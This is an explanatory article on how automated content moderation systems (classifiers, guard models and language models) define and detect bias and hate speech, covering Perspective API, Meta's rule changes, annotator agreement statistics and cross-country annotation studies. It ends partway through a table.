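# Bias as a Contested and Culturally Variable Concept in Automated Content Moderation

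## What does an automated moderation system do when it flags bias?

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find, score, label or remove posts, or to screen what people and AI models write to each other. Social media companies use it on posts and comments, and AI companies use it on conversations with chatbots. Some of this software is used to detect bias, meaning prejudice against a social group or an unfair generalisation about one. People disagree about which statements are biased, both within and between countries, religions and disability communities. The software must still return a result for every text, and that result depends on a definition that somebody chose, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

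"Bias" has a second meaning in this field. Engineers call a detector biased when it makes more mistakes about some groups or dialects than about others. This unequal error is a fault in the software and can occur in a system that has nothing to do with prejudice, such as a spam filter.

### One post, three detectors

A hypothetical post reads, "The new accountant is Jewish, so our money is in good hands." The sentence is a friendly compliment, but it relies on the association of Jews with money, which antisemites have used for centuries. A colleague might mean it kindly, a Jewish colleague might be joking, and an extremist might intend it as a coded signal to his followers. A detector, meaning any system that judges whether a text is biased, hateful or toxic, often has only the words as evidence.

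A trained classifier is a model that has learned one narrow task from labelled examples. Its makers collect many posts and ask annotators to label each one, for instance as "toxic" or "not toxic". When several annotators label the same post, an aggregation rule such as majority vote combines their answers into one label. Training then adjusts the model until its outputs come close to those labels. The classifier gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform hides posts that score above a chosen threshold, say 0.7, or sends them to a person. Perspective API, the free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026, works this way.

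A classifier could give the accountant post a low score because it contains no insult, or a high one because the word "Jewish" appears often in abusive posts. In neither case would the classifier have assessed the stereotype. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raw scores of such classifiers do not correspond to the severity of a text or to the share of annotators who would flag it, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. The paper also points out that researchers often choose a threshold study by study without reporting it.

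A guard model is a language model trained to screen another model's inputs and outputs against a list of harms. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a note to welcome a new accountant, and the chatbot's draft contains a sentence that may be biased. The guard model processes the request and the draft, then returns either a category of harm, such as hate speech, or a verdict that the text is harmless. The company that runs the chatbot then shows or blocks the draft.

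The labels used to train a guard model may come from other models. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one for finance, medicine and law, with 13 categories of harm and one for harmless text. Three commercial language models from different developers labelled the training examples, and the team kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category. They discarded a text that all three models judged unsafe if one labelled it violence, one harassment and one hate speech. The rule removed 4.8% of the examples they had generated for the three professions. This makes the training data cleaner but removes the texts whose kind of harm is least clear, and the accountant post might well be one of them.

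A general language model can flag bias without special training. The operator puts a written policy and the post into the prompt and asks for a verdict. Given the rule "flag any statement that ties a trait to a religious group", the model should flag the accountant post. Given "flag only statements that insult a religious group or call for its exclusion", it should let the post through. Changing the definition requires only an edit to the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels and retraining. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also accept a policy in the prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition. Real policies also leave gaps. A ban on "harmful stereotypes" may not specify whether a compliment can be harmful, in which case the verdict depends on the model's training.

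### How far Meta relies on language models

The third kind of detector is entering commercial use. In March 2026 Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that "over the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified these systems as tools built on large language models. Meta said they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), its rules would stay the same, and people would still write them and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

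The change was further along than "the next few years" suggests. In June the *Financial Times* reported, as described in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. That half refers to work that used to go to people; older automated systems already handled a great deal of material before any person saw it. The new systems were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they carry over those reviewers' reading of the rules.

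Meta says that in its tests the language models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a *Guardian* report of late November in which staff described systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta responded with the same two percentages, which are averages and don't show how the models perform on hate speech. The five early results in the March announcement concern scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation, a hijacked account and a fake shop, where people mostly agree on what a violation is. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has received public comments on the use of language models in moderation, including CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

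### Thresholds and errors

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless post that it flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts break a rule, and that a classifier gives these results:

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Rightly flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
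| 0.5 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 60 | 6 | 40 |

When a language model applies a written policy, the policy's wording involves the same trade-off. "Flag if in doubt" acts like a low threshold, and "flag only clear cases" acts like a high one.

Platforms can report such results as very different percentages. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of the posts it acted on that truly broke its rules. With the threshold at 0.8 in the example, precision is 60 out of 66, or 91%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about the same figure for Facebook in mid-2026, and 92% for Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. Yet Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different totals. Six wrongful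 flags are 9% of 66 flagged posts and 0.06% of 10,000 posts. Neither percentage reflects the 40 violations that the classifier missed.

All of these numbers depend on someone knowing which posts broke the rule. Meta has people label a sample of the posts it acted on. Two people may review the same post, and if they disagree, a third breaks the tie. This is a sensible check for scams, but for the accountant post it means that a two-to-one vote settles whether the removal counts as correct, and the published figure does not show the disagreement.

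Counting a detector's mistakes separately for each group can reveal unequal error. If a detector flags 2% of harmless posts in standard American English and 6% in African-American English, speakers of the latter have their harmless posts flagged three times as often. These percentages are invented, but Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers flagged African-American English disproportionately. They suspect that the classifiers react to dialect markers and to the names of groups. A detector that reacts to group names could treat Jewish users badly even if its owner means it to protect them, because they have more reason than most people to write the word "Jewish". Correcting unequal error also requires a judgment about bias in content, because nobody can count the harmless posts in either group without first deciding what "harmless" means.

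### Toxicity, hate speech, bias and stereotype

Companies and researchers often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and a detector for one can be a poor detector for another.

Toxicity is rude or hostile language, whether or not it targets a group. "Whoever designed this junction is an idiot" is toxic but not prejudiced. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic, meaning a trait that a law or policy protects, such as race, religion or disability. "Landlords should turn Muslims away" contains no rude word, but it would count as hate speech under many policies because it calls for excluding Muslims. People disagree about how far hate speech extends beyond such cases.

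Bias in content is a wider category that includes prejudice expressed without attacking anyone, as in "I'd rather not have a deaf manager, meetings are hard enough". A stereotype is a generalisation that ties a trait to a social group, and people dispute whether it has to be false, negative or harmful to count. "Dutch people are tall", for example, is true on average and offends hardly anyone. The accountant post is not toxic, but it contains a stereotype unless stereotypes must be negative. Whether it is biased depends on whether a flattering generalisation can be unfair. A policy that gives enough weight to the history of the idea could also class it as hate speech.

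Researchers also overlook these differences. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found a recurring pattern in which researchers set out to study hate speech or political incivility but measure toxicity instead, without mentioning the difference.

### From a concept to a measuring instrument

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided this work into four levels, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply a version of their scheme to AI in *Position*. The first level is the background concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. Someone narrows this to an explicit definition, the second level, which Hartmann and colleagues call the construct. The third level is an instrument for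 measuring the construct, such as annotation guidelines, a classifier or a rule for combining labels. Applying the instrument to texts produces the measurements, which are the fourth level.

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. Their steps, with the points at which people can disagree, are these:

- **Concept to construct.** The researchers choose which groups to cover, for instance women, people over 40 and disabled people. They choose a definition, and then observable signs of it, such as language that equates a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of such phrases in a text gives the score. People can disagree about the groups, the definition and the signs.
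- **Construct to instrument.** The researchers decide who will count the phrases: linguists, members of the groups in question, or cheaper crowdworkers. They write guidelines with examples and counterexamples. People who accept the same definition can still disagree about whether the guidelines express it.
- **Instrument to measurement.** The researchers choose which texts to sample, and annotators apply the guidelines. Here two careful people can read the same sentence differently, and a tired one can slip.

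The accountant post would score zero on this instrument because Jews are not among the groups in the example and a compliment about money matches none of the signs. The post would pass even if an annotator followed the guidelines perfectly, because the first step had already excluded it. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, write that machine-learning practitioners appear to skip this step and go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. The instrument still relies on a definition, but outsiders can find it only by examining the guidelines and labels.

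Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish disagreements about how to measure a concept from disagreements about what it means. Better guidelines or more data may resolve the first kind, which is technical, but better measurement can't resolve the second, which is about values. They find that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over what fairness is. A team arguing about a bias detector's accuracy can easily mistake a disagreement over the definition of bias for a technical one.

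They also use a person's height to show when averaging repeated measurements works. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. The errors in heights reported on dating websites do not average out, because men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Averaging annotators' labels also assumes that all the annotators are trying to measure the same thing. If half of them count flattering stereotypes as bias and half do not, the average depends mainly on which annotators the company hired.

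Consistent results don't prove that a definition is good either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, uses Jacobs and Wallach's distinction between reliability (getting stable scores over time) and validity (measuring the intended thing). A language model that passes the accountant post all thousand times it is tested is perfectly reliable, but whether it is right depends on the construct it is supposed to measure.

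### Counting agreement

Before they train or test a detector, researchers usually check how far their annotators agree. The simple percentage flatters them. When most posts are harmless, two people who flagged posts at random would still agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

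A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 posts. Both flag the same 5 posts, each flags another 5 alone, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90. If each had flagged a tenth of the posts at random, both would flag a given post with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

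The annotators' 90% agreement is therefore less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Of the 15 posts flagged by at least one annotator, both flagged only 5. Kappa also depends on how common flags are. If each annotator had flagged 50 posts and they had again agreed on 90 of the 100, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Comparing kappas from two datasets can therefore mislead if one has a much larger share of flagged posts.

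Kappa does not show why annotators disagree. A score of 0.44 can come from two annotators who share a definition but work carelessly, or from two careful annotators, one of whom counts the accountant post as bias while the other takes it as a compliment. More training might help the careless pair, but for the careful pair it would amount to telling one of them to adopt the other's definition.

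## Whose definition of bias does a detector encode?

At least six decisions determine what a detector counts as bias. Someone tells annotators which definition to follow, lists the harms and groups to cover, chooses the annotators, picks an aggregation rule, sets the threshold and later retrains the model. Different people usually make these decisions. A company's policy staff may list the groups while its engineers write the guidelines, a contractor recruits the annotators, and a customer who knows none of them sets the threshold. Academics who build a dataset make every decision up to the final labels, and anyone who trains a detector on it inherits their choices.

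Those choices are often hard to trace. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other abusive text in 36 languages. Dataset creators gave no definition of what they labelled for 23 datasets (17%) and borrowed one from earlier work for another 71. They reported nothing about who the annotators were for 78 datasets, and reported the annotators' political leanings for only three. The most common way to combine annotators' labels, used in 48 datasets, is a simple majority vote. Nine other datasets exclude texts on which annotators disagreed.

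### Perspective API, decision by decision

Perspective API shows how these decisions can diverge. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment sections of the *New York Times*. Its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than most of its competitors publish about their products.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make people leave a discussion". But Hartmann and colleagues point out that annotators were told to label a comment toxic if it met either condition. If 30 of 100 comments are rude, 20 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both, the published definition covers 10 comments and the annotators' instructions cover 40. The model learned from the annotators' labels, so its users were working with a wider definition than the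 published one.

To apply the condition about leaving, annotators also have to predict what other people will do. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on the site after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Toxic posts can evidently hold some readers' attention, even if they drive others away. An annotator therefore has to imagine a particular reader, and Jigsaw's definition does not specify one.

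Jigsaw also did not document who the annotators were. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Outsiders could measure these odd results but not explain them, because the cause could have been the annotators, their instructions or the choice of training texts.

Perspective's users chose the score above which a comment counted as toxic. Many researchers used 0.7, although Jigsaw had scaled the scores against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than on most websites. Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that measures the wrong thing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets in several languages and found that, on average, 38% of those with the highest hate scores were offensive but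 did not target a protected group. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the hate speech would also have caught many tweets that were only offensive.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving its users version numbers. Retraining is useful because new slurs and coded phrases keep appearing. But when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for testing whether language models produce toxic text, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the prompts themselves had not changed. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for an improvement in safety.

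Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with migration. Perspective's definition will still outlast the service. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter training text for language models, so its scores affected what those models learned. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released.

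Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could create the same dependence, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Users can partly avoid this risk by requesting the version dated September 2024, which OpenAI's *Moderations* also lists, but they still cannot inspect the labels it was trained on.

### Which groups the written policies cover

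The list of protected groups is the easiest part of a definition to change. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026), which grades the explanations that models give for hate speech verdicts, makes this list a setting. Users can load the list of the United Nations, Meta, YouTube or Twitter, or write their own. An explanation earns credit for naming the target of an attack only if that target is on the chosen list.

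Current lists overlap a good deal. The table compares Meta's rules for posts with the hate categories in OpenAI's moderation service and in three versions of Meta's guard model, Llama Guard.

| Written policy | Disability | Caste | Class | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules for posts, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Direct attacks on people, in two tiers of severity |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Yes | Yes | No | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate |
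| Llama Guard, first version | Yes | No | No | Hateful, derogatory or demeaning sentiments |
| Llama Guard, a later version | Yes | Yes | No | Hateful content and negative stereotypes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Text that demeans or dehumanises |

The wording comes from Meta's *Hateful conduct*, OpenAI's code library as hosted on unpkg, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* and a later edition of it, and NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*.

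None of the five policies protects class. "Poor people are a drain on the system" could still count as harassment under OpenAI's separate category for abuse of any target. Meta gives some protection to occupations, but only when a post mentions them together with a protected characteristic. Its policy therefore covers contempt for Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, but not contempt for cleaners unless the post also mentions a characteristic such as caste.

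Policies that cover the same groups can still lead to different decisions about a post. The post about the Jewish accountant doesn't explicitly demean or dehumanise anyone, so it would probably pass Llama Guard 4. The later version in the table also covers "negative stereotypes", but leaves open whether a flattering stereotype can be negative. Meta bans the claim that Jews control financial institutions, but the post praises one accountant and doesn't make that claim. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, as permitting positive references to a protected group, which comes close to approving the post outright. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AI2, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but no definition of it.

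Meta alone uses several definitions at once. Its *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers ban slurs in any context, even where ordinary users may post them. When Meta released the first Llama Guard, it noted that the model's categories did not necessarily match the company's internal policies. Llama Guard 3 takes its categories from MLCommons, a body with members from industry, universities and civil society, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how whoever deploys the model can rewrite them. OpenAI gives its customers less control. Its *Moderation* guide tells developers to use the results to enforce their own policies, but OpenAI sets the categories, so a developer who wants to protect people from class prejudice cannot add a score for class.

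### Meta's rule changes of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and rewrote much of it. The list of protected characteristics stayed the same. What changed was the list of things that people may not write about them, as a comparison of the current text with the version that Meta used before shows:

| Statement | Earlier rules | Rules since January 2025 |
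|---|---|---|
| Women are household objects | On the list of dehumanising comparisons | No longer on the list |
| Calling a transgender person "it" | On the list of dehumanising comparisons | No longer on the list |
| "I hate" or "I can't stand" a protected group | On the list of expressions of contempt | No longer on the list |
| Gay people are mentally ill | An insult about mental health | Expressly allowed |
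| Women should not serve in the army | Economic exclusion | Expressly allowed |

Meta also narrowed its ban on harmful stereotypes. The earlier rule covered stereotypes with a historical link to "intimidation, exclusion, or violence", and the new one leaves out "exclusion". A few changes made the policy stricter, such as an explicit ban on arguing that a protected group should be in prison. Other parts are unclear. In the introduction, Meta still promises to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the detailed list below it now mentions only statements that a group makes people sick. A moderator or language model judging "I hate immigrants" could find support in the policy for either removing it or leaving it up.

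A language model with Meta's policy in its prompt can apply a rule change the same day, but a classifier trained on 2024 decisions will continue to flag comparisons of women to household objects, which Meta stopped prohibiting in January 2025. Such a change can also alter Meta's error figures even if the software stays the same. Removing a post that called gay people mentally ill would have counted as correct on January 6, 2025, and as a mistake two days later.

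Meta made the decision, and outsiders had little influence on it. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reported that the Board also asked Meta to drop the word "transgenderism" from the new rules because it was not neutral. The rules still contained the word in October 2026.

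### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

A detector applies more than its written policy, and many detectors run without a detailed one. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems to find out how much their working definitions differ. The systems were OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, four general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large) and Perspective API.

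The researchers built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, and a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most sentences then called for hostility or violence. The researchers used the same 7,668 sentences for every group, 958,500 in all, and added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences as a check. The list included groups defined by race, religion or disability, but also Republicans, anti-vaxxers, college students and Nazis. Some groups were referred to by slurs as well as neutral names.

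The table gives the average scores for two of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The published text gives no figure for Mistral Large on Christians.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
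| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – | – |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

Average scores for "woke people" ranged from 0.417 to 0.943 on identical text, partly because the systems do not share a scale. The moderation services return a measure of confidence that a text breaks a rule, Perspective returns a toxicity score, and the language models rated each sentence from 1 to 10. Mistral's service also gives high scores to nearly all hostile text. Its average for all 125 groups was 0.943, the same as its average for "woke people", so the high score is not evidence that it treats that group differently from the others.

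Comparing two groups within one system avoids most of this problem. OpenAI's service scored hostile sentences about Christians almost twice as high as the same sentences about "woke people", while most of the other systems showed a much smaller gap. (Mistral's scores for both groups were close to the maximum, which left little room for a gap.) The likely reason is OpenAI's definition, which lists religion but not political outlook as a protected characteristic and classes hateful content about unprotected groups as harassment. The system may therefore be applying its maker's list rather than scoring inconsistently. The averages by category fit this explanation. Across all seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822 and sentences about race 0.786, compared with 0.576 for class and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists.

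For users, the yes-or-no decisions matter more than the scores. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. They do not report how many sentences about each group the services flagged, but the average scores narrow the range. Mistral's average of 0.943 for "woke people" means it flagged at least 85% of those sentences. OpenAI's average of 0.814 for Christians means it flagged at least 69% of those, but its average of 0.417 for "woke people" could mean it flagged anywhere from 3% to all of them. The two services may therefore have disagreed about most of the sentences on "woke people" or about hardly any. Perspective has no built-in cut-off, so its users would have to choose one.

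The language models gave both a rating and a verdict. The rating at which they switched from "safe" to "flag" depended on the group. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost any sentence that contained the worst racial slurs, whatever rating they gave it. Mistral Large switched at about 0.4 for Christians and about 0.5 for Asians. Two systems can therefore disagree on the score but agree on the verdict, or the reverse. The systems do disagree, but the gap of 0.526 is a poor measure of how much.

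Careless prompts do not explain why the language models disagree. In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences, and some of the prompts varied the definition of hate speech. Each model gave highly consistent results across all ten, with an agreement statistic above 0.9, but the models still disagreed with one another.

The positive sentences, which were meant to reveal false positives, revealed another difference in definitions. Mistral's service gave sentences that praised white nationalists scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02. Whether Mistral's scores are mistakes depends on whether praise for a racist movement counts as hate speech. The systems also differed on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was anti-Black, Claude scored these sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, evidently giving the slur more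 weight than the compliment, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. A platform that chooses one of these systems also adopts its definition of hate speech, perhaps without knowing it.

### Tests on the models of 2026

All seven systems in that study are now old. The closest thing to a replication is *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which tested four current Chinese models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Wang and Song put each of seven groups into 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Unlike Fasching and Lelkes, they compared the models' yes-or-no decisions directly.

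The models were at least 95% accurate overall, with hateful and harmless cases weighted equally. But changing only the group changed Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates and DeepSeek's on 6.2%. MiniMax's verdict changed on 0.9%, so a model can be nearly consistent.

Most of the inconsistency concerned women. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.2%, compared with an average of about 0.9% when the same sentences were about the other six groups. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but passed the same sentence about women as "personal dislike". DeepSeek's gap was smaller, at 4.4 percentage points. The models' stated reasons may not have produced their verdicts, but the verdicts are inconsistent under any definition that protects both groups.

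Wang and Song repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which names sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women went from 8.3 points to 6.7 for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition had a clear effect on sentences about immigrants. It mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 began to pass attacks on immigrants that it had flagged before, on the ground that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups".

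All four models also gave the same answer in some cases where HateCheck marks that answer as wrong. For example, they all flagged "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although it targets no protected group. In these cases the models apply a wider definition of hate speech than the benchmark does, and calling the difference an error assumes that the benchmark's definition is right.

This test is narrower than the one in 2025. It covers seven groups instead of 125, uses only English, and includes none of the leading American models. But it shows that current models with nearly perfect overall scores can still apply one definition to women and another to everyone else.

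### African American English

The best-known case of unequal error concerns dialect. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They traced part of the problem to annotation. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when its dialect was pointed out to them, so changing the guidelines could change the labels.

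Those classifiers are older, and developers have since worked on the tendency to react to single words. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes how the company generated training sentences with a blank for the subject. It filled the blank with a group such as "Latino" to make a hateful example, or with an object such as "black blanket" to make a harmless one. Training on 69,000 of these examples made an earlier version of the model noticeably better at finding hateful content.

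The 2026 tests suggest that merely naming a group now causes fewer false positives. In Wang and Song's data, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of these 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. When the researchers compared identical sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

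Reclaimed slurs remain a serious problem for detectors. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and guard models, along with Perspective, on 300 posts that contained one of three slurs (anti-Black, homophobic or sexist). At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority judgment, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was worst for the anti-Black slur, where the best kappa was 0.04 and most were below zero, so the systems' verdicts were almost useless for predicting how Black annotators had read those posts.

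Some of these results reflect the design of the test. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its makers built it to screen requests to chatbots, and it had no way to answer "reclaimed". The researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", and they treated its policy as fixed although Meta documents how to rewrite it. Most of the models also date from 2024. But GPT-4o and the other general models were asked directly about reclaimed use and still agreed poorly with the annotators.

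Changing the written policy helped in some cases. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language does not break the rules, it recognised more of the reclaimed posts. Its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so part of the gain came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, much as raising the threshold would. The same kind of instruction made Llama 3 less accurate.

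Neither 2026 study tested posts that use the grammar and vocabulary of African American English but contain no slurs, so the 2019 finding may or may not hold for current language models. Checking this would require pairs of harmless posts with the same meaning in both dialects, labelled by people who speak both.

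## Do people in different countries and groups judge the same post differently?

People in different countries judge the same posts differently, but people within the same country also disagree a great deal. In a study of 21 countries, differences between individuals accounted for about eleven times as much of the variation in ratings as country and region together.

### Five countries that share a language

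Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared countries where people could read the same posts without translation. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 English posts, of which 980 come from an older, mostly American dataset and 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. To find posts from these four countries, they asked residents which groups people in their country often insult and in what words, then searched Reddit and comments on YouTube news channels.

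The researchers recruited 1,061 annotators in those four countries and the United States, gave them a United Nations definition of hate speech with examples, and asked them to label posts as hate or not. Five people from each country labelled every post, and the majority's choice became that country's label for the post.

All five countries' labels matched on 56.2% of the posts. One country differed from the other four on 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18%. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Average agreement across all ten pairs was 78.8%.

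Local knowledge explains some of the splits. Majorities in four countries labelled a post containing a British slur for Travellers as hate, but the Australian majority did not. Australian and British majorities labelled a complaint that Malays act "holier than thou" as hate, but the Singaporean majority did not. Countries also agreed less about the posts from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa (76.2% on average) than about the mostly American ones (80.5%), so a dataset of American posts probably understates how much countries disagree.

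Two of the researchers looked for the likely reasons annotators disagreed on 400 of the 692 contested posts. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. The researchers inferred these reasons from the posts, and their initial judgments agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.56).

### Telling a group difference from noise

On average, two countries' labels differ on 21% of posts, but much of that disagreement would occur without any cultural difference. If 60% of people in both Singapore and South Africa think a post is hateful, the majority of a random panel of five from either country will call it hateful about 68% of the time. Panels from the two countries will therefore disagree 43% of the time, even though opinion in both countries is the same.

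Lee and colleagues measured this noise by mixing labels from different countries. For each post, they drew two random groups of five from all 25 labels, took a majority vote in each, and checked whether the votes matched. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed on about 81% of posts. The average pair of countries agreed only about two percentage points less often. Singapore and South Africa agreed with each other seven points less often than the random groups, far outside the range produced by chance, while Australia and Britain agreed almost three points more often. Nationality does make a difference, but most of the disagreement between an average pair of countries would also occur between any two small panels.

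Singapore's labels may differ from the others partly because they are noisier. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic like kappa that can handle many annotators, was 0.46 among the American annotators and 0.34 among the Singaporeans. When annotators agree less, a vote of five is less stable and will match other countries' votes less often. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, examined the individual labels in CREHate and found that two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American did. Lee and colleagues also recruited annotators through three companies, one for Singapore, one for the United States, and one for Australia, Britain and South Africa, so some of the gap may reflect the companies' different workforces.

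But noise probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. On posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, it still matched 95% of the American labels but only 87% of the Singaporean ones. Telling the model to judge whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not improve its match with the Singaporean labels.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, reduce the comparison of groups to one number:

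group association index = agreement among members / agreement between members and outsiders

An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. An index above 1 means that they agree more with one another than with outsiders. An index below 1 means that they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the category combines people with different views. To test whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles while leaving the labels in place. If the resulting random groups often produce an index just as extreme, chance could easily explain the real group's index.

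### The same comments in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset large enough for this method. It contains ratings by 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", plus five plainly harmless comments as an attention check. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

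The comments came from the public datasets of Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective API. The researchers chose half because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, and another 40% because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Agreement on ordinary posts would be higher.

The table gives Prabhakaran and colleagues' results for these ratings, with both kinds of agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

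| Group | Among members | With outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
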